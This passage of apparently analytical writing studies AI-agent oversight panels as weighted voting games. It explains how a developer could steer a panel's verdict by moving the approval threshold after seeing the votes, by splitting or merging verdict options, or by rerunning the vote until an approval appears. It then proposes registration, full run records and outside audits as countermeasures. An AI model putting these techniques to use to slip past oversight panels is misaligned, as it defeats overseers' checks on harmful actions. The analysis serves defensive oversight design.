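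In a weighted voting game, each bloc has a fixed number of votes and any alliance can form, whereas Barr and colleagues fix the coalition and let its votes change. Voting power is therefore a better measure than seat share if the blocs bargain over each decision. Even then, the Banzhaf index of voting power has a weakness because it treats every alliance as equally likely, including one between blocs that never agree.

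### Changing power through the quota or the membership

Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues, in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, study how an organiser can change players' power by moving the quota. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, lowering the quota from 3 to 1 reduces the heaviest player's Banzhaf index from 3/4 to 1/4. Setting the quota at the smallest weight always makes all players equally powerful, because anyone can then win alone. For any player, some quota gives that player strictly more power than every lighter one. But no quota gives every player a different amount of power if there are at least three players and each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8.

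An algorithm can quickly check whether any quota would make a given player powerless, but deciding which of two quotas gives the player more power is much harder. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that this second problem is complete for PP, or probabilistic polynomial time. A typical PP problem is to decide whether most ways of setting the variables make a logical formula true, whereas a typical NP problem is to decide whether at least one does. Comparing power is a PP problem because it involves counting the groups for which a player is pivotal.

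An organiser can also change members' voting power by adding or removing members. Rey and Rothe introduced this problem in *Structural Control in Weighted Voting Games* with the example of a committee whose organiser invites extra participants, or picks a meeting time that excludes some. In an example from Kaczmarek and Rothe's *Controlling weighted voting games by deleting or adding players* (2023), the players have weights 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the quota is 6. The player of weight 2 can change the outcome only by joining the player of weight 1 and one player of weight 3. If the organiser removes the player of weight 1, the player of weight 2 has no power. Lowering the quota in proportion to the total weight, from 6 to 5⅓, would not restore that power, because a player of weight 3 and the player of weight 2 together have only 5.

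Rey and Rothe prove that raising or lowering a player's power by adding players is PP-complete when the number of additions is fixed. When the limit on additions is part of the input, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) prove in *Control by Adding Players* that the problem is complete for the harder class NP^PP, for both indices. The organiser has to search for the right players to add, which is an NP task, and measure power after each possible choice, which is a PP task. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games*, prove the same for deleting players to lower or maintain someone's Banzhaf index.

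Kaczmarek and Rothe concede that NP-hardness gives no real protection against modern solvers, but argue that problems as hard as these are "completely out of reach" for such solvers. That claim depends on the enormous weights in their proofs, which are powers of ten with exponents that grow with the size of the problem. As Zuckerman and colleagues note, both indices are quick to compute when the weights are small. An organiser can then check any proposed change quickly, so the problem is in NP, where solvers often succeed. Even with large weights, a panel of 20 agents has only about a million groups to count.

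When votes have equal weight and the question has a right answer, power is even easier to compute. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, give a group of classifiers a score of 1 if its majority is right, ½ if it ties and 0 if it is wrong. A member's Banzhaf value is the average amount it adds to the scores of the groups it could join. In a yes-or-no vote of n members, w of them wrong, each member that is right has the value

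(number of ways to choose w of n members + 1) ÷ 2ⁿ

If 12 of 20 agents are right, each of those 12 has a value of 0.12. If 18 are right, each has a value of only 0.0002, because the majority rarely depends on any one of them. Averaging these values over many test cases shows which members help most in close votes. Sarpe and colleagues use the values to decide which classifiers to keep, but an organiser who wanted a worse panel could use them to decide which to remove.

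### The developer as organiser

The manipulator in Barr and colleagues' model has one budget and one type of action. A developer that runs its own panel has more options, and most are free. It may choose the agents, the list of verdicts, the threshold and the voting rule, and it can hold the vote again if it dislikes the result.

*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) comes closest to modelling such an organiser. Its attacker can add and delete candidates, add and delete voters, and bribe voters, all in one single-winner election. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms that plan the best combined attack for several voting systems, and an example of a system in which a combination is NP-hard although each type of attack is easy alone. The main model sets a separate limit for each type of action. A fast algorithm for this model can also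 be used to solve the version with one shared limit, by trying every way of dividing that limit among the types of action.

Barr and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the threshold, and they leave such changes to future work. The table shows what a developer could do to the panel of 20 after seeing its votes, which were 8 for "approve", 2 for "approve with logging", 3 for "hold" and 7 for "reject".

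| Threshold | Votes a verdict needs | Verdicts that count | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | All four | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 15% | 3 | Approve, hold, reject | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| 20% | 4 | Approve, reject | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| 40% | 8 | Approve | 8 of 8 (100%) |

With a 40% threshold, "reject" falls one vote short and the approving side is unanimous. A threshold that high would look suspicious, but it is easy to find. The result changes only when the threshold passes a verdict's vote count, so with m verdicts there are at most m + 1 cases to check. A developer who can also buy whole votes, or add and remove agents, can run Barr and colleagues' algorithms once for each case, so the problem stays in P.

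Barr and colleagues also leave open the splitting and merging of parties, which they say is common in practice. On a panel, the equivalent is changing the list of verdicts. Suppose the developer replaces "reject" with three verdicts that each give a reason, and the seven votes split 3, 2 and 2. Only three of them still count, and the coalition has 8 of 14 active votes, or 57%. Merging the two approving verdicts without splitting "reject" saves the two votes for logging but gives the coalition only 50%. With both changes, the coalition has 10 of 16 active votes, or 62.5%, and the action goes ahead. Each change has an innocent explanation, since asking for reasons is good practice and a shorter list of approvals is simpler.

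The third gap concerns several manipulators with different aims. Suppose a defender who wants to block the action acts first and changes one "approve" vote to "reject". The attack that needed one changed vote now needs two. If the defender acts last, changing one vote is enough to undo the attack. When neither side knows what the other will do, the cheapest plan against the original votes may be useless, and the model would need to predict both sides' strategies. It would also need a rule for cases where both try to buy the same voter.

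### Voting again until the answer is yes

A developer doesn't have to change the panel at all if it can repeat the vote. Suppose a panel wrongly approves a certain bad action 5% of the time, and the developer runs it ten times and keeps the best result. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one approval is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If a panel wrongly approves a request 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 runs is 64%. Even with an error rate of only 0.5%, the chance is about 5% after ten runs. Rerunning the vote costs nothing in the election model, because nobody has bribed a voter or changed the membership. It can also happen without any intent to manipulate the panel, as when an engineer rewords a blocked request and tries again.

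The 40% figure assumes that the 5% error rate comes from agents' answers varying at random from run to run. If the panel always gives the same verdict on a given action, and is wrong about 5% of bad actions, repeating the vote doesn't change the result. Real panels probably fall in between, and a developer can add variation by changing the prompt or the models.

In other uses of AI, repeating a test and reporting only the preferred result can raise scores considerably. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot ranking that let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real leaderboard, submitting several identical copies of a model could also give an advantage.

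Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied researchers who use language models to label text and then test hypotheses on the labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and a handful of differently worded prompts. Where there was no real effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These results show that a few ordinary-looking choices can be enough to change a study's conclusion. They don't predict how often a developer could reverse a panel's verdict on one dangerous action, because changing a few labels can change the result of a significance test.

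### Commitments that limit the developer

The election model takes the rules as given, so the developer would have to fix the agents, prompts, verdicts, threshold and voting rule before seeing the action. The developer then could not choose a 40% threshold after seeing that "reject" got 35%. Baumann and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they test, but they did not test whether registration works. Registration would have little effect if the developer had already tried many panels on similar actions and registered the most lenient one, much as companies on Chatbot Arena did with their chatbots. The record therefore has to include trials from before registration.

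Recording every run also makes it possible to base the decision on all of them. If an action needs approval in at least six of ten independent runs, the panel with a 5% error rate wrongly approves it about three times in a million. Repetition, which made the panel less reliable before, now makes it more reliable, as the jury theorem predicts. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same action. Developers have good reasons to revise a blocked request, but if every revision starts a new record, a trivial edit escapes the old one.

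Because the developer owns the computers that write the record, someone outside the company needs a copy that the developer cannot alter. An auditor would learn little from the final verdict alone. Baumann and colleagues say that a manipulated analysis is virtually impossible to tell from a legitimate one after the fact. They also found that 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate at around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers added model labels without correcting for their errors. An auditor may therefore learn more by having people judge a small random sample of actions than by rerunning the developer's panel, though nobody seems to have tested this on oversight panels.

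Under these commitments, the developer can still choose lenient agents at the start and register them openly. The auditor could limit this by choosing some of the members, or by drawing them at random from a longer list after the developer has submitted the action.
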